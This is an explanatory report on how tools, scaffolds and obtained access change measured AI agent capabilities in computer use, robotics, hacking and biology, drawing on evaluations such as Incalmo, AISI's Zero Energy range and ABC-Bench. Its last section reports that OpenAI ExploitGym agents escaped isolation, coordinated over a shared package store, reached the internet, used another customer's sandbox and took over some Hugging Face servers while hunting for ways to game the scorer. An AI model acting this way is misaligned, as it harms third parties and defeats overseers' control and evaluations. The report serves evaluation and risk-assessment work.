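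The gain in precision is clear on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test in which the model must find a button or other control that covers, on average, less than 0.1% of the screen (0.1% of a 1920 × 1080 display is a square about 45 pixels wide). Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found 82.3% of these targets unaided and 87.9% with Python tools. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, found 79.5% without tools and 87.6% with them, so the tools helped the newer model slightly less.

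Scaffolds seem to have contributed less, but enough to distort comparisons between models. Before testing Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, Anthropic fixed a bug in the tool that enlarges part of the screen and raised the limit on each of the model's turns from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then retested older models and found that it had been underreporting their scores. Vellum, a software company, gives Opus 4.7's revised score as 82.8%, only 0.6 points below Opus 4.8's 83.4%. Anyone who compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7's old published score would have credited the new model with an improvement that came from the test set-up.

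Another feature of the scaffold, *batching*, lets a model send several actions before it sees the next screenshot. On OSWorld 2.0, batching raised Opus 4.7's full completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2% but left its partial score almost unchanged. The gain amounts to about five of the 108 tasks, and some of it could be luck.

Batching matters much more when testers limit the number of steps, because a batch of actions counts as one step. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives GPT-5.5, which batches its actions, a partial score of 46.7% with 150 steps and 49.5% with 500. Opus 4.7, which took one action at a time, went from 20.3% to 49.1% with the same limits. A tester who stopped at 150 steps would have thought GPT-5.5 was more than twice as good as Opus 4.7, although the two were about equal with 500 steps.

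### Clicking or typing commands

An agent with a screen can usually open a terminal window, so it can type commands as well as click. On OSWorld 2.0, clicks made up 27% of actions and terminal commands 25%.

Models divided their effort differently between clicking and code. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs, which worked well when the software had a clear structure but less well when an important constraint appeared only on the screen. Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between the two. MiniMax M3 often switched between them without settling on either. It scored zero on 45% of its attempts, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. The switching may be a result of MiniMax M3's difficulties rather than their cause, since a weak model that gets stuck will naturally try something else.

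Other scaffolds provide both screen control and command-line access directly. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) has tools for clicking and typing on the desktop, and a separate role that runs commands on the same machine to inspect files and process long documents. If such a system beats a screen-only agent, the gain could come from the command-line access or from the way the scaffold divides the work.

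### Tools that models leave unused

*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) better isolates the effect of extra tools. It compares agents that have only the screen with the same agents when they can also call ready-made functions instead of clicking through menus. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting such tools.) Most models did better with the functions and needed fewer steps. For example, Qwen3-VL's success rate rose by 5.9 points to 31.3% with a 15-step limit.

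But the models often ignored the functions, and the highest tool invocation rate in the study was 36.3%. Models that called tools more also tended to be more accurate, but this doesn't show that the calls caused their success, since a more capable model may be better at both using tools and solving the tasks.

Training is a likely reason for the low rate. A model that learned from recordings of people clicking through menus will tend to do the same, even if its instructions describe a quicker way. It may also fail to recognise from a short description that a function does what it needs. Further training can change the habit, as it did when Lin and Xu taught Qwen3-8B to use its Python interpreter early.

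Extra tools can also hinder a model. In *OSWorld-MCP*, with a limit of 50 steps, one model scored 0.6 points lower when given tools on the tasks they were meant to help with, and took 8 more steps on average. Another model gained 18 points on those tasks and took 14.5 fewer steps. The drop of 0.6 points may be chance, but the extra steps suggest that the first model struggled with the tools. Even strong models spend effort working out what tools do. On OSWorld 2.0, this made up 13.8% of the agents' activity, more than the 10.1% they spent carrying out actions.

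The same tools can greatly improve a model's results on one task and make almost no difference on another. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without a place to run code and a tool for cropping images. In one test, the model writes code that recreates a three-dimensional object from pictures. The overlap between its version and the original rose from 0.437 without the tools to 0.843 with them (1 would be a perfect match), apparently because the model could look at what it had made and correct it. On GDP.pdf, the test of requests about PDF documents, it met 85.4% of the grading criteria without tools and 85.1% with them.

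By the same measure, the older Fable 5 went from 82.7% without tools to 87.1% with them on GDP.pdf. Most of the much larger gain suggested by its earlier published scores probably came from comparing two scoring methods, because the 29.8% without tools apparently counted only requests completed in full.

An evaluator who connects a tool and sees no improvement should check whether the model called it. If it didn't, the test measured only the model's ability without the tool.

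### Physical surroundings on a screen

Aggarwal and Welleck argue that a robot's surroundings can be presented as one more program on a screen. They built four programs that display a scene and provide controls for exploring it or marking things in it. One agent, running on two of Google's Gemini Flash models, operated all four with a mouse and keyboard. They entered it in four competitions at ECCV 2026, a computer-vision conference, changing only the program it used.

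The agent came first at marking the part of a scanned room that a person would touch to do a task, such as a drawer handle. It came second at picking out moving objects in videos that match a description, third at finding a place by asking a guide for directions, and sixth at following written directions through a 3D scene.

These are good results for an agent that nobody had tuned for the competitions, but none involved moving a robot. The agent also relied heavily on the software. In the video competition, it clicked on an object, and a separate model traced the object's outline through every frame. Like the calculator in the addition example, that model supplied a skill the agent may not have had. The winning score was also low in absolute terms, with an average precision of 25.9 out of 100, against 21.5 for the best rival.

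Aggarwal and Welleck also offered the same operations as text commands through an API instead of as buttons, and compared the two interfaces on a sample of tasks from each competition.

| Task (Aggarwal and Welleck) | API | Screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following written directions | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Asking a guide for directions | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Marking the part to touch | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
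| Picking out objects in video | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

Neither the API nor the screen was consistently better, so an evaluator would have reached much the same conclusion on these tasks with either. The lack of an API is therefore weak protection, because an agent at this level of ability loses little by using the screen.

Another experiment came closer to controlling a robot, using a simulation with two robot arms and a gift box. Aggarwal and Welleck used the same 1,000 demonstrations to train Qwen3.5, a general model with 9 billion parameters that reads text and images, and π₀.₅, a model designed for robots. On 1,000 new instances, Qwen3.5 succeeded 56% of the time and π₀.₅ 59%, a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen3.5 took about 0.4 seconds to write each action, fast enough for a set-up that supplied one camera image per second.

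So a general model can learn to control simple arms without special components for movement. But Qwen3.5 was trained on these exact tasks, and the experiment doesn't show how it would have done without that training. Aggarwal and Welleck also expect humanoid robots to be harder to control, because humanoids have many more motors and the model would take longer to write out every movement as text.

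### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much a general model helps people program robots, a kind of help known as uplift. It divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude did more of the tasks and took about half as long as the other team. Anthropic had also tested whether the model, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck at the first stage, connecting to the robot.

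In *Project Fetch* (June 2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy reported giving Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same tasks. A researcher plugged a laptop running Claude Code into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands, but did not otherwise intervene. The model connected to the robot's camera and laser sensor and wrote software to steer the robot, track its path and recognise the ball.

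On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took a total of 9 minutes 35 seconds, averaged over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. The comparison overstates the model's advantage somewhat, since the people were beginners and an expert would have been faster. But Opus 4.7 clearly improved on Opus 4.1, and Ilie and colleagues say the improvement did not come from any concerted effort to make the models better at robotics. An evaluator who had connected a robot to Claude in August 2025 would have recorded a failure, and that result would have been out of date within ten months.

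Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and into position to knock it back, but controlled the push poorly. People steering the robot by hand could do this with practice, because they saw the ball drift off course and adjusted the next push. Neither human team had managed to write a program that could fetch the ball, though a researcher with more robotics experience later did. Ilie and colleagues think that current models could probably write one too, given more time and a better scaffold.

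None of the tasks required low-level control of the robot's legs, which the manufacturer's software handled. Opus 4.7 also didn't have to react quickly, because it wrote programs that ran on the robot instead of choosing each movement as it happened. That is a sensible way for a slow model to control a fast machine, but when the model writes the program, it has to anticipate whatever might go wrong.

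Newer models have improved quickly in simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran that test itself, and it has not yet reported whether Fable 5.2 can fetch the ball.

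## What do specialised tools add in hacking and biology?

A screen or a command line is useful for almost any task, but hackers and biologists also use tools made for their own fields, such as programs that search a network for weak points or predict a protein's shape. An agent can carry out an entire attack on a network in software, whereas work in biology eventually requires a person or a machine to handle liquids and living cells.

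### A debugger for a language model

In early 2024, language models looked poor at finding security flaws in software, scoring low on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Two researchers at Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws, then built a framework called Naptime that let a model work more like a human researcher. SC Magazine's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research* lists Naptime's tools as a debugger, a code browser, a Python tool and a tool for reporting results.

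With Naptime, Glazunov and Brand (2024) raised the top score on the benchmark's "buffer overflow" tests from 0.05 to 1.00. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. On a harder set of memory tests, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

The first result is a twentyfold improvement, from 0.05 to the maximum score of 1. The second is about threefold. A likely reason for such large gains is that these flaws depend on exactly where data sits in memory. A model without tools has to work that out by reading the code, while a debugger shows it directly. Like the calculator, the debugger does exact work that language models do badly.

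Glazunov and Brand thought the tools still needed substantial progress before they could matter to working security researchers. The old scores had poorly reflected what the models could do with ordinary equipment, and the new ones came from a test of basic skills that was now partly saturated.

### From plans to actions

Breaking into a company usually means taking over one machine and using it to reach the next. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. It counted a network as beaten if a system reached at least one important machine or file in any of five attempts.

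The best existing set-up, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. Singer and colleagues read the logs from ten of the networks and found that 47–90% of this set-up's commands, depending on the model and network, were irrelevant to the goal. Another 6–41% were attempts at the right step with the wrong command. One wrong command could end an attack, because an agent that failed to enter a machine never saw the machines behind it.

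Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo, a layer of software between the model and the network. The model now chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, instead of writing low-level commands. Ordinary programs carry out these tasks using established security tools. Incalmo also records what the attack has found so far, and the model can query this record instead of keeping everything in its context.

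With Incalmo, the same model successfully attacked 37 of the 40 networks. Each successful attack took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. The system captured every important target on only nine networks, but the command-line set-up never captured more than 24% of the targets on any network.

To find out which parts of the layer mattered, the researchers removed some and repeated the test with ten models on ten networks. Without the record of findings, the models beat between one and five fewer networks. Without the five broad tasks, no model beat any network, even though the models could still choose from 19 smaller ready-made actions that did much the same things. So access to the right tools was not enough unless someone packaged them at a level where the model could plan.

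Model size mattered less than the Incalmo layer. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while large models with a command line succeeded on two. When Singer and colleagues replaced all the programs that carried out the tasks with copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried. The programs were therefore supplying skill the model lacked. The model seems to have contributed something too, since Caldera, an automated attack system with over 1,000 actions and no language model, also did badly.

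Incalmo's attacks used only publicly known flaws, and nobody was defending the networks. Even so, an evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 with a command line in 2025 would have reported that it could hardly attack a network at all, and one research group's software would have overturned that result.

A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen suggests that this was still true of weaker models in 2026. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm gave each model an attacking machine and let it issue one command at a time, with no supporting software. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. A model that had ranked 15th matched the leader once Booz Allen gave it an attack harness.

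This result comes from one firm's own test of one model, so a harness may not do the same for every other model. It is also consistent with Liu and Han's results for strong models, because they compared scaffolds that all worked well, while Booz Allen compared no scaffold with one made for the job, on a model that was far from the best.

### What $36 buys

Attackers can improve their own tools. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small computing budget and no help from experts or stronger models. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in an existing hacking scaffold. The budget was eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, for a total cost of less than $36.

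They tried five ways to spend it:

- making more attempts at each exercise
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign its scaffold.

On 36 exercises from a hacking contest for high-school students, the unimproved agent succeeded 58% of the time in a single attempt. The best use of the budget raised the success rate to above 81%. Rewriting the instructions worked best and required only one extra call to the model per attempt. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful transcripts also helped, but longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less.

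These exercises were easy and the model is now old. UK AISI's later experiments with 50 million tokens cover much harder tasks. But Wei and colleagues' distinction between targets that an attacker can reset and targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts is still useful.

A program copied onto the attacker's own computer can be reset. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, five independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

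1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.76.

A live login page keeps track of failed attempts and may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. The attacker may get only one attempt, in which case the chance of success stays at 25%. Raising it requires improving the agent beforehand, which takes more computing, so a small computing budget helps much less against such targets. Wei and colleagues recommend separate risk assessments for targets that keep track of failed attempts and targets that don't.

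An agent making repeated attempts also needs a way to recognise success, which hacking nearly always provides. Agents can therefore improve themselves at hacking without an expert to judge their work.

### Harder ranges

A *cyber range* is a simulated network for practising attacks. In the first half of 2026, AI models were solving UK AISI's ranges in quick succession. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the attack on a weakly defended company network, and then became the first model to solve "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system. It solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

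AISI responded with harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for the business, for system management and for research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the agent to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route.

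The agent began on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but had no login details for the network. Its goal was to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research area's administrator, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time, hours | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
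| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this range is at least 78%. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

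*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the successful models "built or repaired their own tools". They also formed hypotheses about the protected services and designed experiments to test them, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. In 2025, Singer and colleagues had to write the software that turned a model's plans into working attacks. By the end of 2026, the strongest models could supply much of that software themselves.

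### What the Zero Energy conditions leave open

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public could do with the released model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 91.5% figure is hard to convert into a probability of stopping an attack. An attacker can rephrase a request after a refusal, but a 15-hour attack requires the model to cooperate many times, which gives the safeguards many chances to stop it. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. These protections would not help if somebody stole the model and ran it elsewhere.

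Zero Energy ran automatic protection software on its machines, but it had no security team or AI system to respond to alarms. A median run of 15.4 hours would give a real security team most of a day to cut the attacker off, if the attack was conspicuous enough for them to notice. A defended network is also a target that remembers, in Wei and colleagues' sense, so an agent might not get to try one idea after another. The test therefore shows that the models can find a way through good passive defences when they have time to experiment, but it does not show that they could do so while defenders were responding to the attack.

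The third condition was a mistake. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router on the range let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal systems directly, though AISI had intended them to take over an outside machine first. So the test provides no good evidence about the first stage of a break-in, but it is better evidence about an attacker who already has a way in, for example through a careless employee. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the error doesn't explain the difference between the models.

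Some smaller differences from a real network also made the attack easier. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Other differences could have made the attack easier or harder. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. It also had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which attackers commonly exploit.

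AISI also says its result could be too low, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the agent might improve it. AISI did not measure any of these effects. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability. That seems fair, since none of the conditions casts much doubt on the rise in ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to the two Astra models, though they matter a great deal when estimating the risk to a particular company.

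### Tools for designing biology

Biologists also have specialised software called *biological design tools*, which are models trained on large sets of biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, instead of ordinary text. Some predict a property. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein. Others generate new sequences. Drug and vaccine researchers use these tools, but someone might also use them to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. One survey found more than 1,100 biological AI tools released since 2019.

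These tools are hard to use, which has so far given some protection against misuse. Many come as a collection of code with no convenient interface, and the user has to choose the settings, format the data and deal with errors. An agent that can do this would let someone ask for a result in plain English. Anyone can already download the tools, so the missing affordance in this case is a competent operator.

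An early test suggested that agents could not use specialised biology tools well. OpenAI reported in its o1 system card that a fine-tuned GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time on a task using AlphaFold, and that o1 never succeeded.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It covered seven models, four of them closed (including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) and three open-weight.

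In the first part, the researchers asked agents with web access to name a suitable tool. Thirty-two questions described a function, such as generating protein structures. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on these when they had to choose from a list of 53 tools, and they did nearly as well without the list. Another 29 questions described a goal with some potential for harm and left the agent to work out what kind of tool the goal required. Scores there mostly fell between 30% and 70%. Some of the drop came from refusals, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the second may simply have been harder.

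The second part asked agents to run two tools. EVEscape predicts which mutations could help a virus escape antibodies, and ESM3 generates new protein sequences. With EVEscape, agents had to reproduce results that the tool's developers had published, after Lee and colleagues had removed the answers from the files. With ESM3, they had to produce a new version of a known protein. Each agent made ten attempts at each version of a task.

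Agents that agreed to try the EVEscape task usually succeeded, but seldom on every attempt. When they failed, they had often understood the code and chosen a sensible approach but made one mistake handling the data. On the task using ESM3 and a harmless fluorescent protein, open-weight models did about as well as closed ones. They may still differ in their ability to do biological design, because the test was too basic to reveal differences at higher skill levels.

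Some failures had nothing to do with biology. Grok 4.3 often gave up on ESM3 when it detected no graphics chips on its computer, although the ordinary processor was enough, according to its instructions. METR would call this a spurious failure, since a user with no training in biology could correct it in one sentence. Lee and colleagues think that even an inexperienced person could prevent many of the errors they saw by checking the agent's work.

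They had also expected agents to do better with more biological information in the prompt. The extra information helped with the fluorescent protein but not consistently elsewhere, and most agents did worse with it on an influenza protein. An expert user therefore can't easily predict which information an agent needs.

The strongest closed models refused many of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused the EVEscape task for Lassa virus in every attempt, so the test does not measure their ability on it. A developer could measure this by running the same tasks on a helpful-only version. Lee and colleagues call such refusals a brittle defence when they depend on how much of the purpose a user reveals.

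All of this took place on computers. The researchers had installed the tools in advance, and they did not check whether any of the proteins would work. A real design project would generate many candidates, filter them and test the best in a laboratory. The study shows that agents can operate these tools. It had no human comparison group, so it does not show how much the agents would add to what a biology student could do alone.

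### Agents against biologists

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) did include people. SecureBio, which works to prevent biological catastrophes, developed this benchmark, which has three tasks. In the first, an agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer piece. In the second, it tries to design an order that the suppliers' safety checks would miss. In the third, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join the DNA.

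The human participants had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They could not use AI, had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. Their average scores on the three tasks were 33%, 22% and 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the first task, and two other models scored 100% on the third. Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks.

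However, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the task about safety checks every time. The scores leave out refusals, so these three models have no meaningful score on it. It was the hardest of the three tasks for the models that did answer. It has no published method, whereas the other two tasks follow widely available written procedures.

The human scores are also a rather low baseline. Between 9 and 13 people's results counted for each task. The average submission took about five hours, so the time limit probably held many of them back. They lost marks for programming mistakes as well as biological ones. A laboratory would normally divide this work between a biologist and a programmer, who might do much better together. But someone planning harm may not have such a pair, and would not need one if they had an agent that combined both skills.

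### When hands are needed

Liu and colleagues tested the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, and a commercial kit for joining DNA. The model saw the robot's deck through a webcam, and a human assistant told it what was in each container and gave it the kit's instructions. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the program. When the program failed to start, the assistant passed on the error message and the model corrected the fault in one step. The fault was usually an equipment name in the wrong form.

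All three experiments produced the correct DNA, which the researchers confirmed by sequencing it. The model did better here than it had in simulation with the same tools, so the simulated test understated what it could do in practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model hadn't always checked its programs in the simulator, while in the laboratory it had to keep correcting them until they ran.

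Three successes are too few to establish reliability. A system that worked only 40% of the time would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding three times in a row. The kit is also designed to work for anyone who follows the instructions. The robot did the measuring and mixing, but people still set out the materials, put the finished DNA into bacteria and sent samples for sequencing. The model did direct laboratory work, but only for one well-understood step out of many.

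Most people who might misuse a model don't have a laboratory robot and would have to do the work by hand. A controlled trial is the best way to measure whether a model helps them. Active Site, a research organisation that also contributed to ABC-Bench, ran one in the summer of 2025 and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models or with only the internet. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material.

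The language models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people who had them completed the core series of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of that group succeeded compared with 55% of the other, but this could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Active Site estimated that language models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

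This null result is weaker than it looks because so few people in either group finished. If language models had truly doubled the completion rate from 6% to 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the change only about a quarter of the time. The interval is also consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial does provide fairly convincing evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks.

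Models that beat trained biologists at planning and programming on ABC-Bench gave beginners little measurable help with lab work in the trial. A chatbot can explain how to keep cells alive, but the person still has to do it without contaminating them. The trial tested chat assistance, so it doesn't show what the same people could have done with an agent running design software, or with a robot like the one in SecureBio's laboratory.

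### Why software gaps close faster

Wei and colleagues identified two conditions for quick improvement, a clear sign of success and the chance to start again, and both mostly hold in hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra could test an idea against Zero Energy, see the result and try another within the same run, for a total cost of $168. A new tool is also software, so the agent can write it, test it and fix it in minutes.

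Running a biological design tool is similar, in that the agent gets an error message or a result and can easily run the program again. Within about two years, agents went from failing OpenAI's AlphaFold task nine times out of ten to completing many of RAND's tasks, though the tasks were different. An evaluator should expect gaps in agents' ability to use these tools to close about as fast as gaps in hacking, and should not be reassured because a tool is awkward to use.

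A computer-generated protein design is only a prediction, though, and confirming that the protein works takes an experiment. Suppose an experiment lasts two weeks and has a 25% chance of success. Five attempts in a row would take ten weeks and give a 76% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can reset a hacking target could reach the same 76% in an afternoon. Running all five experiments at once saves time but takes five times the materials and more work. A failed experiment also may not show why it failed, whereas the robot in SecureBio's laboratory produced an exact error message that o4-mini could use immediately.

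Better tools could weaken these limits. More accurate design software would mean fewer failed candidates, and automation would replace some of the manual skill. But removing one obstacle helps little while the others remain. If a project needs five steps and a novice has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. A robot that makes one step certain raises that to 6%, and making four steps certain raises it to 50%. Gains in laboratory work may therefore stay small for years and then grow quickly once tools cover most of the steps, so a null result from a trial today is poor evidence about what would happen in a well-automated laboratory.

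Measuring the physical side is also slow. UK AISI can run a new model on Zero Energy in a few days, but Active Site's trial took a summer, and by the time the results appeared in 2026, developers had replaced the models its participants had used.

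## Can a system obtain tools and access that nobody gave it?

A model's lack of a tool for a task is reassuring only if the model can't get one. The models that broke into Zero Energy built or repaired some of their own tools, so a list of the software AISI had installed would have understated what they had to work with. A system's reachable capability includes what it can do with tools or access it obtains for itself. An agent might write a tool, find it over a network, or get a person or another agent to do the work.

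### Rebuilding a biological tool

Some developers of biological design tools publish a paper about a tool but keep its code and trained model private, to protect sales or make misuse harder. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) points out that keeping them private may not work if agents can rebuild the tool from the paper.

Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested this at AISI and SecureBio with three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given shape. RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures. The third tool designs drug-like molecules, and its developer has never released the code. (The researchers don't name it, for commercial reasons.)

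Each agent received the tool's training data and either the abstract of its paper or the full text. It then had 12 hours on one graphics chip, without internet access, to build and train its own version. The researchers scored that version on one measure from the original paper, using test data the agent never saw, and divided the result by the original tool's score. The table gives averages over three attempts.

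| Score as % of the original tool's (Muthupandiyan and colleagues) | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Molecule tool, abstract only | Molecule tool, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 | 109.5 | 101.6 | 100.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 90.5 | 100.8 | 99.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 100.7 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9 | 76.7 | 100.5 | 99.9 |

The molecule tool is the only one of the three with private code, and every agent matched it. But the test measured only the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules, which doesn't show that any of these molecules would work as a drug. The researchers also rated the tool the simplest of the three.

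The ProteinMPNN result is more impressive in one way, because Opus 5, working from the abstract, did better than the tool's official training code. That code reached only 89% when the researchers ran it on the same chip for 12 hours. Opus 5 probably designed its training to suit the short time limit and the single measure. It may also have remembered the original code, which has been public since 2022. A second model that read the transcripts found signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, and the code Opus 5 wrote from the abstract alone overlapped with the original more than any other agent's did. Agents would probably do worse with an equally complex tool that they had never seen.

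No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known protein structures from a stored list instead of training a generator. Two attempts by Opus 5 scored close to 60%, but almost none of their proteins contained a beta sheet, one of the basic patterns in natural proteins. The official code scored zero in the same 12 hours, so the agents may have had too little compute.

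An average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool, so all 72 attempts cost about $1,500. The scaffold mattered for one model, Kimi K3. In shorter tests on ProteinMPNN with the full paper, it scored 71.9% in a simple ReAct loop and zero in Claude Code, probably because of faulty tool calls.

### What restricting access can still protect

In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (published by the research organisation GovAI in 2026), Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents can help people modify and build biological tools as well as use them.

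Their example of a modified model is Evo 2, which was trained on DNA sequences. As a safety measure, its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to train Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and Claude Code never refused. The modified model was clearly better at predicting the sequences it had trained on, but the improvement on new sequences was smaller and not statistically significant.

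Righetti and colleagues think this model adds little risk, because other public models already do better. Lukosiute also had published training code that the experts who first removed the safeguard did not have, so the comparison with their several weeks of work doesn't fairly measure what Claude contributed. Still, AISI reached a similar conclusion in its study of open protein models, where leaving out dangerous data worked, but the effect did not necessarily last through further training.

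Building a new tool also takes data, which may be the hardest part to obtain. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to assemble. ReproBAIT shows that keeping code private provides little protection, but it gave its agents the training data, so it didn't test how much keeping data private would help.

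Righetti and colleagues therefore want developers to verify who uses powerful biological tools. They want governments to restrict access to dangerous new pathogen data and require checks on DNA orders. They also ask AI companies to test whether their models can modify or build biological tools, something the companies did not appear to do systematically. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) gives a related reason for broader tests: an agent and a biological tool together may have abilities that tests of each alone would miss.

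### The OpenAI agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to retrieve a flag by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but they could all install software from the same internal package store.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that an agent with an impossible task then used the store to leave a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents were exchanging messages there. About 1,200 eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

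The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Perhaps 30–40% of ExploitGym tasks can't be solved in the intended way. The agents had quickly worked out how to generate the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check their method. It didn't, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

| Affordance | What OpenAI intended | What agents obtained |
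|---|---|---|
| Other agents | Complete isolation from each other | A message board with about 1,200 participants |
| Network | Software packages from an internal store | The open internet |
| Computing | The agent's own sandbox | A sandbox that another company's customer had rented |
| Hugging Face | No direct access | Working login credentials, then control of some of its servers |

OpenAI had some warning, because on June 26 an agent had gained administrator control of the package store, where agents were already leaving messages. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw and switched to a fresh copy of the store on July 6, which erased the messages. It restarted experiments on July 7, and by the next day agents were communicating again. This required only the ordinary permissions for installing packages, not administrator control.

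The agents also got around the limits on their individual budgets. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and much more budget left, and that second agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A test of one agent with a fixed token budget would therefore have underestimated what the group could do. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped.

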